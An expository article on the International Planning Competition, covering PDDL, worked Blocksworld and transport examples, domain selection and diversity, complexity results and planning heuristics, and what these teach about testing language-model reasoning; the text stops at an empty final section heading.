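# Lessons from the planning competitions for testing AI reasoning at controlled difficulty

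## Planning problems and the planning competitions

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence. Its programs, called planners, take a description of a starting situation, a goal and the available actions, and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Since 1998, researchers have compared planners at a recurring contest, the International Planning Competition (IPC). Each planner must handle many kinds of problems, all written in one formal language, without being adapted by hand to any of them.

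The organisers of the planning competitions had to choose types of problem, produce specific problems of each type, order them from easy to out of reach, and keep entrants from tuning their programs to the test. Researchers who measure how well a language model (a text-generating system such as GPT-5) reasons by giving it puzzles of increasing difficulty face much the same tasks.

### Classical planning and a three-block example

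Classical planning is the oldest and simplest form of the problem. *An Overview of the International Planning Competition* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2019) defines it by a deterministic, fully observable environment, in which every action has one certain outcome and the planner has access to every relevant fact from the start.

Formally, let F be the set of all facts that could be true. A state s is a subset of F, the facts that are true at one moment; all other facts are false. An action a has preconditions pre(a), the facts that must already be true; add effects add(a), the facts it makes true; and delete effects del(a), the facts it makes false. The action is legal in s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it turns s into the state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). A problem specifies a start state and a goal G ⊆ F. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to a state containing every fact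 in G, with each action legal in the state where it is applied.

Blocksworld makes a good first example. It has a table, some blocks, and a hand that holds one block at a time. Five kinds of fact describe any situation: `(on x y)`, block x sits on block y; `(ontable x)`; `(clear x)`, nothing sits on x and the hand is not holding it; `(holding x)`; and `(handempty)`. There are four actions. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack the block it holds on another, or unstack a block from the one beneath it. In PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language that the competition uses, the last of these looks like this:

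```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?upper ?lower)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?upper)
                     (on ?upper ?lower))
  :effect (and (holding ?upper) (clear ?lower)
               (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?upper))
               (not (on ?upper ?lower))))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders that a planner replaces with actual blocks. The hand can take block c off block a only if c is on a, nothing is on top of c, and the hand is empty. Afterwards, the hand holds c, a is clear, and those three conditions are no longer true.

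A concrete problem goes in a second file, which lists the objects, the start and the goal:

```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects a b c)
  (:init (on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b)
         (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
  (:goal (and (on a b) (on b c))))
```

Block c sits on block a, and block b stands beside them. The goal is a tower with a on top, b in the middle and c at the bottom, which can be built in six actions.

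| Step | Action | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | c on a; a, b on table; b, c clear; hand empty |
| 1 | unstack c from a | holding c; a, b on table; a, b clear |
| 2 | put down c | a, b, c on table; a, b, c clear; hand empty |
| 3 | pick up b | holding b; a, c on table; a, c clear |
| 4 | stack b on c | b on c; a, c on table; a, b clear; hand empty |
| 5 | pick up a | holding a; b on c; c on table; b clear |
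| 6 | stack a on b | a on b; b on c; c on table; a clear; hand empty |

Planning researchers call this small problem the Sussman anomaly. A program that handles the two goals one after the other gets into trouble whichever it takes first. If it moves c out of the way and puts a on b, it has to take a off again before it can put b on c. If it starts by putting b on c, a is at the bottom of a three-block tower. The good plan begins on one goal, finishes the other, and then returns to the first.

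No shorter plan exists. Block c has to come off a, because the hand cannot lift a while c is on it. Block b has to move from the table onto c, and a has to move from the table onto b. All three blocks therefore have to move, and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to release it.

PDDL describes a planning problem in two files. The domain file defines the type of problem by listing its kinds of object, facts and actions. The instance file defines a particular task, with specific objects, a start and a goal. Because the files are separate, the same Blocksworld domain file works for three blocks or three hundred. Unlike a program that only stacks blocks, a planner accepts any domain file with a matching instance file, including domains created after the planner was written.

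The standard for a good answer depends on the kind of planning. In satisficing planning, any valid plan is acceptable, but a lower-cost one is better. A plan that briefly puts c on b before moving it to the table takes eight actions and is still valid. In agile planning, only speed matters, so the eight-action plan found in a hundredth of a second beats the six-action plan found in a minute. Optimal planning requires a plan with a guarantee that no other plan has a lower cost. That guarantee took a few lines of argument for three blocks, but for large instances it is usually far more work than finding a plan, so the competition's organisers have tended to give optimal planners smaller instances.

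### From 1998 to the blind evaluation of 2008

Drew McDermott of Yale University organised the first planning competition in 1998, according to ICAPS, the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, where the contest now takes place. McDermott and colleagues designed PDDL mainly to make the competition possible, since planners that read different input formats cannot compete on the same problems. Nine more editions followed by 2023, at first every two or three years and later every four or five. PDDL grew over the same period, and the 2002 version, for example, added numbers (such as fuel and distance) and actions that take time.

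Before 2008, competitors ran their own planners on problems that the organisers released in stages, so a team could adjust its program between batches. In the International Planning Competition's *Call for Participation (Deterministic Part)*, the organisers Minh Do, Malte Helmert and Ioannis Refanidis announced that teams would hand over their source code and that the organisers would run it on domains and instances unknown to the competitors. In the International Planning Competition's 2008 rules, the organisers called this blind evaluation the biggest difference from earlier competitions. The rules also required every team to publish its code so that others could double-check the results. The organisers had promised in the call to publish the exact scoring method well in advance. According to the International Planning Competition's *News* (2008), the descriptions for optimal and satisficing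 planning went up on 9 February, seven months before the results were due.

The International Planning Competition ran under strict rules that year, according to its results poster. Teams submitted their planners before seeing any domain and could change them afterwards only to fix bugs, and the organisers compared the old and new code line by line. Every planner got 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory for each instance, with 30 instances per domain. LAMA won the main satisficing contest with 235.58 of a possible 270 points, compared with 175.73 for the baseline, a reference planner outside the ranking. In the optimal contest, the winner, Gamer, solved 115 instances, one fewer than the baseline.

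### The tracks of 2023

Later editions added more kinds of contest. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports five tracks, a record. Classical planning has had separate optimal and satisficing contests since 2004. It gained an agile contest in 2014 because the satisficing score had mostly ignored speed.

| Track (2023) | What is special about it | Entries | Winners |
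|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | The basic problem, with no extensions | 65 | Ragnarok (optimal); Scorpion Maidu and Levitron (satisficing); DecStar (agile) |
| Numeric | Quantities such as fuel or energy | 6 | Versions of NLM-CutPlan in every contest |
| Hierarchical | Big tasks come with recipes for splitting them into smaller ones | 11 | PandaDealer where the order of subtasks is fixed; Linear-Complex, Linear-Simple and PANDApro where it is partly open |
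| Learning | Programs train on easy instances, then solve unseen ones from the same domain | 6 | GOFAI |
| Probabilistic and reinforcement learning | Actions with uncertain outcomes | 4 | DiSProD, the only entrant to complete a working final submission |

Researchers have since reused the learning track to test language models. The track used ten domains from earlier competitions, including Blocksworld. Each entrant received about 100 easy instances per domain and had up to 24 hours to learn from them. The organisers then tested it on 90 new instances per domain, 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard. The winner scored 508.5 of 900 points, less than LAMA, which scored 517.6 without learning anything about the domains.

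The 2011 version of LAMA also did well in the classical track, where the organisers included it as a baseline. No entrant beat it in the agile contest, and only three did in the satisficing one, so it was reasonable to ask whether planners had improved at all in 12 years. To find out, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Museum*, got 29 planners from past competitions working on modern machines. They ran them all on 42 domains from the contest's history up to 2018 and counted how many instances each could solve in 30 minutes (its coverage). Many of the original instances had become too easy for modern planners, so they used larger ones.

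Fast Forward, from 2000, solved 537 instances. The 2011 LAMA solved 781, Saarplan from 2018 solved 926 and Levitron from 2023 solved 953. The best planner of each competition since 2008 beat the best of the one before, although the gain from 2018 to 2023 was the smallest. The newest planners are not the best on every domain. On Scanalyzer, a domain from 2008, hardly any planner solves more than 20 of the 30 instances, but System R, a planner from 2000, solves all of them.

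### The 2026 competition

The 2026 contests kept the rule of unseen problems, and the Oxford Robotics Institute's *GOALS@ICAPS Recap* describes the benchmark set as new. In the numeric tracks, the International Planning Competition again offered optimal, satisficing and agile contests. It allowed at most two configurations of a planner per track, so that nobody could gain an edge by entering many near-copies. The organisers presented the results at the ICAPS conference in Dublin that summer. The entrants in all three contests included several planners built on Heidelberg University's *Count Downward*, which uses a simplified version of a numeric problem to estimate how far each state is from the goal.

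The other novelty was the first International Epistemic Planning Competition. Epistemic planning takes into account who knows what. For example, a goal might be for one robot to learn where a parcel is while another does not. PDDL had no general way to express such problems, so the organisers, Alessandro Burigana and Francesco Fabiano, developed a new language and a program that checks whether plans are correct. They ranked planners first by the number of correct solutions, then by how many instances they could handle, then by time and memory. Second place went to DEPTH, a planner by Halim Djerroud of the French laboratory LISV, according to LISV's *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)*.

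### Why researchers use the format to test AI reasoning

Language models are now given these problems too. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the PDDL domain and task files to DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 and asked each for a plan. They took the domains from the 2023 learning track, which Seipp had helped to organise, and compared the models with the planner LAMA.

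Planning problems are attractive as tests because a program can check the answer. It replays the plan from the start state, tests each action's preconditions, and confirms that the goal facts hold at the end. If a model leaves out step 2 of the three-block plan and tries to pick up b while the hand still holds c, the checker stops there and reports the illegal action. Grading requires no human, and it requires no answer key because any valid plan passes, including one that nobody thought of.

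A tester can also make new problems. The organisers released instance generators for six of the seven new classical domains of 2023. New instances are important for testing language models, because their training data may well contain the published instances and their solutions.

A tester can control the difficulty of a block-stacking problem by changing the number of blocks. Three blocks can stand on the table in 13 different arrangements, and ten can stand in about 59 million. In principle, changing this one number can take the problem from trivial to impossible while the rules stay the same. Scoring a system at each number of blocks gives more information than a single average over a fixed list of questions.

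Each of these advantages is open to doubt. The checker can establish that a plan works, but not whether the model found it by reasoning, remembered it or ran a separate planner. Newly generated Blocksworld instances still belong to a domain that textbooks have explained for decades. A problem with 59 million arrangements need not be hard, because unstacking everything onto the table and then building the towers from the bottom up always works, however many blocks there are. The competition's organisers ran into versions of all these difficulties with ordinary planners, well before anyone tried the problems on a language model. The question is which of the format's advantages hold up in practice, and under what conditions.

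## Choosing the domains

The organisers of a planning competition choose its domains, and that choice can determine who wins. In the 2018 contest for optimal planners, Delfi1 came first with 126 solved instances. The organisers also ran a baseline that searches without a heuristic estimate of each state's distance to the goal, and it solved 118. It did badly on only two of the ten domains, Snake and Spider, which come from a video game and a card game. Stefan Edelkamp and Ionut Moraru, who had proposed this baseline, pointed out in ICAPS's *Proceedings of the 2019 Workshop on the International Planning Competition* (2019) that it would have won without those two domains. By their table of results, it solved 107 instances in the other eight domains and Delfi1 solved 104.

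### Testing the usual way of comparing planners

Researchers who publish a new planner usually compare it with a few older ones on a few well-known domains. Of 12 papers on classical planning at a leading conference in 2000, 11 used Logistics, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, and seven used Blocksworld. *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* (Howe and Dahlman, 2002) lists eight assumptions behind this practice and checks each one. Howe and Dahlman ran 13 versions of seven planners on 2,057 problems, with a 30-minute limit on each, and relied on earlier studies where those had settled the matter. They named the planners with random letters because they were testing the method and did not want to declare a winner.

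| Assumption | What Howe and Dahlman found | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A general planner does about equally well on any sample of problems | Eight of nine planner versions did better on the domains their developers had worked with | No |
| Small differences in how a problem file is written do not matter | Reordering the file changed some results for every planner, on 3% to 40% of problems | No |
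| A basic planner can handle any problem unless its label asks for more | Some labels were wrong, and some planners could not handle features they should have | No |
| The latest version of a planner is the best | New versions were usually faster, but only one planner of four solved more problems | Partly |
| Default settings give close to the best performance | Earlier studies had shown large gains from changing the settings | No |
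| A long enough time limit does not affect the result | Any limit above 15 minutes would have given much the same result | Yes |
| A slower computer affects all planners alike | With half the memory and under half the processor speed, no planner lost more than 7% of its solved problems | Mostly |
| Plans differ in length, so length says something about quality | Plan lengths differed on 38% of the problems that several planners solved | Yes |

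The assumption about samples of problems matters most for choosing domains. Howe and Dahlman tested it by asking developers which domains they had used while building their planners, then comparing each planner's record on those domains with its record on the rest. Planner I solved 113 of 133 problems (85%) from its development domains and 328 of 1,248 (26%) elsewhere, leaving out problems on which it ran out of time. Tuning probably explains part of that gap, but developers may also start with easy problems that most planners can solve, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

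In the other experiment, which did not rely on developers' memories, Howe and Dahlman drew five domains at random, ranked all 13 planner versions by the number of problems solved, and repeated this ten times. They then checked how often the same planner ranked higher in each of the 78 pairs. With five domains, the same planner ranked higher in all ten draws for only 21 pairs (27%). With 30 domains, about half of those available, this rose to 44 pairs (56%). Even then, 22% of pairs had at least a three in ten chance of switching order. Ties account for some of this instability, since a tie counted for neither planner.

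Five domains were often too few to show which of two planners was better. Howe and Dahlman recommended that researchers who claim good general performance should draw their domains at random from the benchmark collection. Researchers with a narrower claim should state it in advance and choose domains that test it.

### Domains from airports, pipelines and power grids

Drawing domains at random helps only if the collection is varied, and in the early competitions it was not. In *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning*, Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues (2006) counted five variants of transport among the seven domains of 1998 and three among the six of 2002. Two of the other three in 2002 involved gathering data in space. Earlier work by Hoffmann had suggested that much of the newest planners' strong performance came from structural similarities between the traditional domains, which suited the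 planners' heuristics.

For the fourth competition, in 2004, Hoffmann and his co-organisers wanted domains that reflected real applications and differed in structure. Earlier organisers had mostly invented a domain with some real scenario in mind. The 2004 team worked from the other end, starting with an actual application and simplifying it until existing planners could cope. This produced five new domains:

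- Airport: moving planes around on the ground without collisions.
- Pipesworld: pumping oil products through a network of pipes.
- Promela: finding deadlocks, states in which no process can continue, in systems of communicating programs.
- PSR: restoring power after a fault in the grid.
- UMTS: setting up several applications on a mobile phone as quickly as possible.

Pipesworld lost the most realism in the process. A real operator can pump any volume of liquid and has to deliver a certain amount of each product. PDDL actions are discrete steps, so the organisers divided the liquid into equal batches that no action could split. The whole network had to use one batch size because any batch might pass through any pipe. Smaller batches would have given the planner far more objects to track. A real customer would accept any batches of the right product, but expressing this in PDDL means listing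 every acceptable combination, so the organisers specified particular batches in the goal.

Hoffmann and colleagues conceded that, after such drastic cuts, they could just as well have made the domain up. But it kept one unusual feature. Pushing a batch into one end of a pipe forces a different batch out of the other end, so moving one object moves several others. The researchers knew of no other transport domain with this property and compared it to Rubik's Cube.

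The Airport domain stayed closer to its source. The team generated instances from a simulation of Munich airport, after Frankfurt and Zurich had proved too large. The main loss was the objective, because PDDL could not easily express the total time planes spend taxiing, which airport operators want to minimise. The planners instead minimised the arrival time of the last plane.

In PSR, changing a few switches may be enough however large the power network is, and the difficulty is working out which ones. This structure was rare among the older domains. In Blocksworld, for example, more blocks generally mean a longer plan.

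### Domains built around a known weakness

Some domains are useful because they are hard for a particular kind of solver. The standard example is Gripper, one of the domains listed in ICAPS's *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*. A robot with two grippers carries balls from one room to another. The solution is easy for a person to see. The robot should take two balls to the other room, drop them, come back and repeat.

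With 20 balls and both grippers empty, a planner that tracks each ball separately distinguishes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to split the balls between the two rooms. Only the number of balls in each room matters, and there are just 21 possibilities for that. Unless the planner treats the balls as interchangeable, it may search through huge numbers of effectively equivalent states.

The 2004 organisers also designed the UMTS domain to mislead planners, but in a different way. Many planners estimate the distance to the goal as if actions never made any fact false. In half of the versions of the domain, the organisers added an action that achieves a needed fact in one step instead of several, but makes another needed fact permanently false. The action looks like a shortcut if a planner ignores this effect, but no plan that uses it can work.

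Such a trap may not work on other kinds of solver. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a later version of their study, Corrêa and colleagues found that language models do especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns, such as Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) and Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 Childsnack tasks, while LAMA solved 18. A tester therefore cannot assume that a domain that is hard for planners is also hard for language models, or the other way round.

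### Who proposes the domains

Each competition needs new domains, and the organisers ask the research community to submit them. Vallati and Vaquero (2015), in *Towards a Protocol for Benchmark Selection in IPC*, set out criteria for a good selection procedure. Other people who follow it should arrive at similar problems. It should not favour any planning technique or planners tuned to the domains of past competitions. The problems should be varied, relevant to real uses, neither trivial nor unsolvable, and few enough that others can rerun the contest.

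The organisers of the 2011 and 2014 competitions had step-by-step procedures for picking instances from a domain, but nothing comparable for picking the domain itself. Vallati and Vaquero called picking domains "still some sort of obscure task" and contrasted this with the approach of the annual competition for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. The SAT organisers sorted candidate application problems into buckets by submitter and underlying problem, and took at most 10% of the test from any one bucket.

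That cap also limits how much a submitter with a stake in the results can gain. *Planning Domain Modelling Competition* (Dold, 2024) notes that people who enter a planner can also submit domains that favour it or disadvantage its rivals. The planning competition's organisers have even cited this in their call for domains as a reason to submit good ones. The SAT competition requires every team to submit problems.

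Dold proposed a separate contest for domains, in which reviewers would judge submissions on criteria such as how natural the description is and whether the difficulty comes from the structure of the problem or only from its size. He did not think that reviewing would remove the bias toward the submitting teams' own planners. If most teams have planners that are good at long plans and bad at handling many objects, their submissions will tend to feature long plans, and a planner with the opposite strengths will be at a disadvantage even if every domain is good. Dold therefore would not let the winning domains make up the whole test unless they were varied enough.

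People from outside the field have less of a stake in which planner wins. The competition's award for an outstanding domain went to a chemistry problem, Organic Synthesis, in 2018 and to a problem about laying out quantum circuits in 2023.

### Measuring the diversity of the 2018 domains

Organisers have mostly judged variety by eye. In the ICAPS workshop volume, Isabel Cenamor and Alberto Pozanco tried to measure it for the optimal contests of 2014 and 2018. They described each instance by 107 numbers, such as how many actions and objects it has and how far a heuristic places the start from the goal. They rescaled each number to lie between 0 and 1, and defined the distance between two instances x and y as

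d(x, y) = |f₁(x) − f₁(y)| + … + |f₁₀₇(x) − f₁₀₇(y)|

where fᵢ is the i-th number. To compare whole domains, they averaged each number over a domain's instances. The average distance between domains was 12.0 in 2014 and 15.6 in 2018, so by this measure the 2018 set was more diverse. Instances within a domain also differed more, by 5.6 on average compared with 4.5.

The measure can show that two domains are near-copies, but it is a weak guide to how planners will perform. Cenamor and Pozanco expected planners to solve similar numbers of instances in similar domains, and this held for most pairs. They also expected more mixed results in domains with more varied instances, but they were wrong. Spider's instances were the most varied and Data Network's the least, yet success and failure were about equally mixed in both.

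### The narrow range of language-model tests

Researchers who build planners now test them on many domains. The test set in *Dynamic Tree Databases in Automated Planning* (2025), for example, has 6,495 classical tasks from 166 domains. But tests of language models tend to reuse a few puzzles, including Blocksworld, the Tower of Hanoi, the Game of 24 and grid puzzles such as Sudoku. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) calls Blocksworld a "canonical stress-test" for planning by language models, and *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) calls it the foundation of many benchmarks.

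Hoffmann and colleagues list Blocksworld, the Tower of Hanoi, Logistics and Gripper among the domains in which every action can be undone. In Blocksworld, a block that the hand has picked up can go straight back, and in the Tower of Hanoi, a disc moved to another peg can be returned. A solver in any of the four can make a bad move and still reach the goal, so a test built from them reveals little about whether a system avoids irreversible mistakes. Such mistakes are possible in Airport.

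The Game of 24 gives the solver four numbers to combine into 24 by arithmetic. A bad step can make 24 unreachable, but a solution takes only three steps. *ChainSearch* (2026) uses six numbers and a variable target, which raises an upper limit on the number of possible states more than 5,400-fold. The search is much larger, but the problem is still of the same kind.

Testers can also drop domains after seeing results. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) left out Floortile, in which robots paint a pattern on a floor, because no existing method scored more than trivially on it. Leaving out a domain where every method fails cannot change a ranking, but it raises every average. If a model solves half the tasks in each of nine domains and none in a tenth, dropping the tenth lifts its score from 45% to 50%. It also means the test would miss later progress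 in that domain. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-4.1 solved none of 45 Floortile tasks, GPT-5 solved 10 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 25.

### Averages over a few domains

The same study shows how much results can depend on the choice of domains. It used 45 new tasks from each of eight domains, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 satisficing contest, by 245 to 234.

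| Domain | What the solver has to do | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 34 | 29 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches | 44 | 23 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on a floor | 25 | 21 |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors by lift | 36 | 45 |
| Rovers | Collect and send data on another planet | 16 | 31 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to their places in a maze | 15 | 22 |
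| Spanner | Collect tools and tighten nuts | 45 | 30 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 30 | 33 |
| Total | | 245 | 234 |

Each solver is ahead in four domains. Without Childsnack, the planner would win by 211 to 201. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight domains, the language model leads in 44 and the planner in 26, so a tester who had room for only four domains could have reported either result in good faith.

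More tasks per domain would not fix this. Suppose a solver's success rate varies between domains with variance B, and its success on single tasks varies within a domain with variance W. Its average over D domains with n tasks each then has a variance of

B/D + W/(D × n)

A larger n shrinks only the second term. A million generated Blocksworld instances would give a very precise measure of how well a model stacks blocks, but no information about how well it would do in a different domain. In the table above, Gemini's lead averages 1.4 tasks per domain, with a standard error of 4.3 if we treat the eight domains as a random sample of planning problems. That lead is too uncertain to predict which of the two models would do better on a new set of domains.

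The ranking of planners can also depend on how results are averaged. Moraru and Edelkamp, also writing in the ICAPS volume, ran five optimal planners on 69 domains from past competitions. Scorpion solved the most problems, 1,208 compared with 1,164 for Complementary2. But some domains had as few as five problems and one had 202, so the total favored planners that did well on the large domains. When they averaged the share of problems solved in each domain, Complementary2 led by 62.1% to 60.1%. Equal weights suit a claim about breadth, although they make a domain with five problems count as much as one with 202. Publishing the result for every domain lets readers check whether the ranking depends on the weights.

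A small test can still be useful if there is a reason for each domain in it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses only five domains. Blocksworld tests goals that interfere with each other, Gripper tests the use of limited resources, and Logistics tests long chains of dependent steps. The other two, about load balancing and a hospital, are new, so models are unlikely to have memorised them. Failure in one of these domains at least suggests where to look for the cause, which a single average score across all five does not.

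New domains also become less useful as tests over time. The 2025 survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* recommends changing the benchmark domains routinely, with planning researchers involved. But using only new domains introduces a bias. In the ICAPS volume, Michael Katz and Silvan Sievers observed that organisers often pick new domains to encourage work on one particular issue, so the winners may do worse on other domains. They suggested still ranking entrants on unseen domains, but also running them on as many old ones as the organisers have the resources for.

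## What makes a planning problem hard

Once a tester has chosen a domain, the usual way to get a harder instance is to add objects, such as blocks, packages or planes. In some domains this barely changes the difficulty, and in others a bigger number in the instance file makes the problem easier. "Harder" can mean four different things:

- More objects: the solver has more facts to keep track of, though not necessarily a longer plan (PSR, the power-grid domain, is an example).
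- Longer plans: the solver has to get more steps right in a row, even if each one is obvious.
- More wrong choices on the way: the solver can take actions that lead away from the goal, or into a position with no way out.
- Tighter resources: a limit on something like fuel rules out most of the plans that would otherwise work.

These four factors often increase together. Adding ten packages, for example, usually makes the plan longer and increases the number of possible routes. So if a solver's score drops as the number of objects grows, that alone does not show which factor is responsible.

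### Any plan or a shortest plan

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size in the worst case. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially (for example, with the square of the input's length), however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to this class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete. *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning* (Rintanen, 2004) cites Tom Bylander's proof that this remains true even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects. An instance with 100 facts has up to 2¹⁰⁰ states. Storing one state takes little memory, but a plan may have to pass through a huge number of them.

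That result applies to planners that must accept any domain, but a single domain can be much easier. Malte Helmert worked out how hard many of the competitions' domains are, covering the first two competitions in *Complexity results for standard benchmark domains in planning* (2003) and the next two in *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (2006). In the table, "easy" means that some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

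| Finding any plan | Finding a shortest plan | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | PSR; the two families of Promela instances used in 2004 |
| Easy | NP-hard | Depots, Driverlog, Rovers, Satellite, Zenotravel, Miconic |
| NP-hard | NP-hard | Freecell, Pipesworld |
| PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Airport; Promela in general |

The domains in the second row are easy for the same reason. A planner can achieve one goal at a time, for instance by delivering one package and then going back for the next, which produces a wasteful but valid plan.

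Airport is hard because planes must keep their distance from each other, so moving one may require moving several others out of its way, as in a sliding-block puzzle. Helmert showed that the shortest plan for some Airport instances has exponentially many actions. Airport stays PSPACE-complete even when at most one action is legal at any moment. The solver then never has to choose between actions, so the difficulty comes entirely from how long the plan may be.

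PSR shows that a domain can be hard for planners even when it is easy in theory. Helmert found a short recipe that always gives a shortest plan. It consists of waiting for the circuit breakers feeding the fault to open, opening every switch that joins a faulty line to one that can still get power, and then closing the safe devices one at a time, as long as each brings power to at least one more line. PSR was still very challenging for the best planners of the time, because a general planner does not have the recipe and has to search for a plan.

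These are worst-case results, and a competition's instances may be much easier. Promela, the domain about deadlocks, is PSPACE-complete in general, but the goal in one of its two 2004 families was only to reach a deadlock among philosophers who share forks. Every philosopher picks up one fork and waits forever for the other, so the plan repeats the same few steps for each of them.

### Blocksworld in two stages

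A planner can solve any Blocksworld instance by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. With n blocks, at least one is already on the table, so the first stage moves at most n − 1 blocks. The second stage also moves at most n − 1, because the bottom block of each tower stays on the table. Each move takes two actions, so the plan has at most 4(n − 1) actions, or 396 for 100 blocks. This method gives the shortest possible plan, six actions, for the three-block problem from the start.

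The two-stage method does not always give the shortest plan. Suppose a is on b and c is on d, and the goal is to have a on d and c on b. The method puts a and c on the table and then stacks both, which takes eight actions. But only one of them has to go on the table. The hand can put a there, move c directly from d to b, and then put a on d, which takes six.

In Blocks World, two blocks can each be in the other's way, and setting either aside solves the problem. A large instance has many circles of blocks that are in each other's way, and one block may belong to several of them. A shortest plan breaks every circle by setting aside as few blocks as possible. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in the early 1990s that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard.

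Finding a plan close to the shortest in length is easy, however. If the goal fixes the place of every block, a method can leave alone any block that is already in its final place with everything beneath it also in place, and move every other block at most twice. Any plan has to move each of those other blocks at least once, so this method's plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest.

The same instance can therefore be two very different problems, depending on how the tester marks answers. If any valid plan passes, a language model that knows the two-stage method doesn't need to search, and adding blocks mainly tests whether it can track a long sequence without mistakes. If only a shortest plan passes, adding blocks also adds hard choices.

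### Dead ends and misleading estimates

Most planners use a heuristic estimate to choose their next step, and the most successful estimates since the late 1990s ignore that actions can make facts false. In the three-block problem, the hand then still counts as empty after lifting c, so the planner can skip putting c down. The shortest plan for this relaxed problem has five actions instead of six. Researchers call the length of the shortest relaxed plan h⁺.

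Such estimates worked so well on competition problems that Jörg Hoffmann, one of the 2004 organisers, set out to prove why. Hoffmann (2005), in *Where “Ignoring Delete Lists” Works*, studied 30 domains, including all those of the first four competitions, and looked for three kinds of trouble:

- A dead end is a state from which no plan reaches the goal. It does the most harm when a relaxed plan still exists, because the estimate then gives no warning.
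- A local minimum is a group of states with the same estimate from which the planner cannot make progress without first passing through states that look worse.
- A bench is a flat stretch. Better states lie beyond it, but the estimate does not show the way.

In 24 of the 30 domains, the estimate leaves no dead end undetected, usually because there are none. In 17 of those 24, the number of steps needed to escape a local minimum has a fixed upper limit, regardless of instance size. Of those 17, 13 have no local minima, and 12 also have a fixed limit on the number of steps needed to escape a bench.

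The limits matter because of how the planner Fast Forward searches. From its current state, it tries all sequences of one action, then all sequences of two, and so on until it finds a state with a lower estimate. The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of steps it must look ahead. In Logistics, two steps are always enough if the estimate equals h⁺, so adding packages leads to more small searches but not deeper ones. Hoffmann showed that, under this assumption, Fast Forward needs only polynomial time in all 12 domains. In practice, it did very well in 11 of them.

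In the six domains where the estimate can miss dead ends, including Airport and Freecell, it can miss an arbitrarily large part of the state space. In Airport, two planes that meet nose to nose on a taxiway can block each other for good. In the relaxed problem, a position that one plane has left stays free even after another plane moves into it, so the two planes pass through each other.

A small Blocksworld example shows how a local minimum arises. The hand holds c, and b sits on a. The goal is to have b on the table with c on top. The real solution takes five actions, which put c down, move b to the table, and then put c on b. The relaxed plan takes only three, because it puts c on b at once and then moves b to the table as if nothing were on it. Putting c down, the correct first step, raises the estimate from 3 to 4. Putting c on b keeps it at 3, but the only legal action after that is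 to take c off again.

Local minima in Blocksworld can be as deep as the tower is high, because rebuilding a tall tower on a different block requires taking the whole tower apart while the planner's estimate of the distance to the goal gets worse. Hoffmann proved that there are no local minima in another version of the domain, which has no hand and moves a block in one action. The puzzle is the same in both versions, and only the description of the actions differs. The planner Fast Forward is much more efficient on the version without a hand, although its plans there are also half as long.

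Hoffmann's classification applies to planners that use this kind of estimate. A dead end can trap any solver that cannot backtrack, but a local minimum depends on the heuristic, so there is no reason to expect a language model to get stuck in the same states.

### The additive heuristic

Finding the shortest relaxed plan is itself NP-hard, so planners approximate h⁺. The additive heuristic, h_add, does this by giving each fact a cost. For a state s:

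- cost(p) = 0 if the fact p is true in s.
- Otherwise, cost(p) is the smallest value, over all actions that add p, of 1 plus the sum of the costs of that action's preconditions.
- h_add(s) is the sum of the costs of all the goal facts.

Hoffmann's article contains a transport problem small enough to work through by hand. A truck and package 1 are at location A, and package 2 is at location B. Package 1 has to go to B and package 2 to A.

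| Fact | Cheapest way to achieve it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Truck at A, package 1 at A, package 2 at B | Already true | 0 |
| Truck at B | Drive there | 1 |
| Package 1 in truck | Load it at A | 1 |
| Package 2 in truck | Load it at B, which needs the truck there (1) | 2 |
| Package 1 at B (goal) | Unload it, which needs the truck at B (1) and the package in the truck (1) | 3 |
| Package 2 at A (goal) | Unload it, which needs the truck at A (0) and the package in the truck (2) | 3 |

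The estimate is 3 + 3 = 6, which matches the length of the shortest real plan (load, drive, unload, load, drive back, unload) only because two errors cancel. The heuristic leaves out the drive back, because in the relaxed problem the truck is still at A after it drives to B. It also counts the drive to B twice, once for each package. With ten packages waiting at B, it would count that drive ten times. The shortest relaxed plan needs the drive only once and has five actions.

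The computation goes over the facts and actions until the costs stop changing, without searching through states. This makes it fast enough for a planner to repeat at every state, or for a tester to run once on each new instance.

### Why the hardest problems lie in the middle

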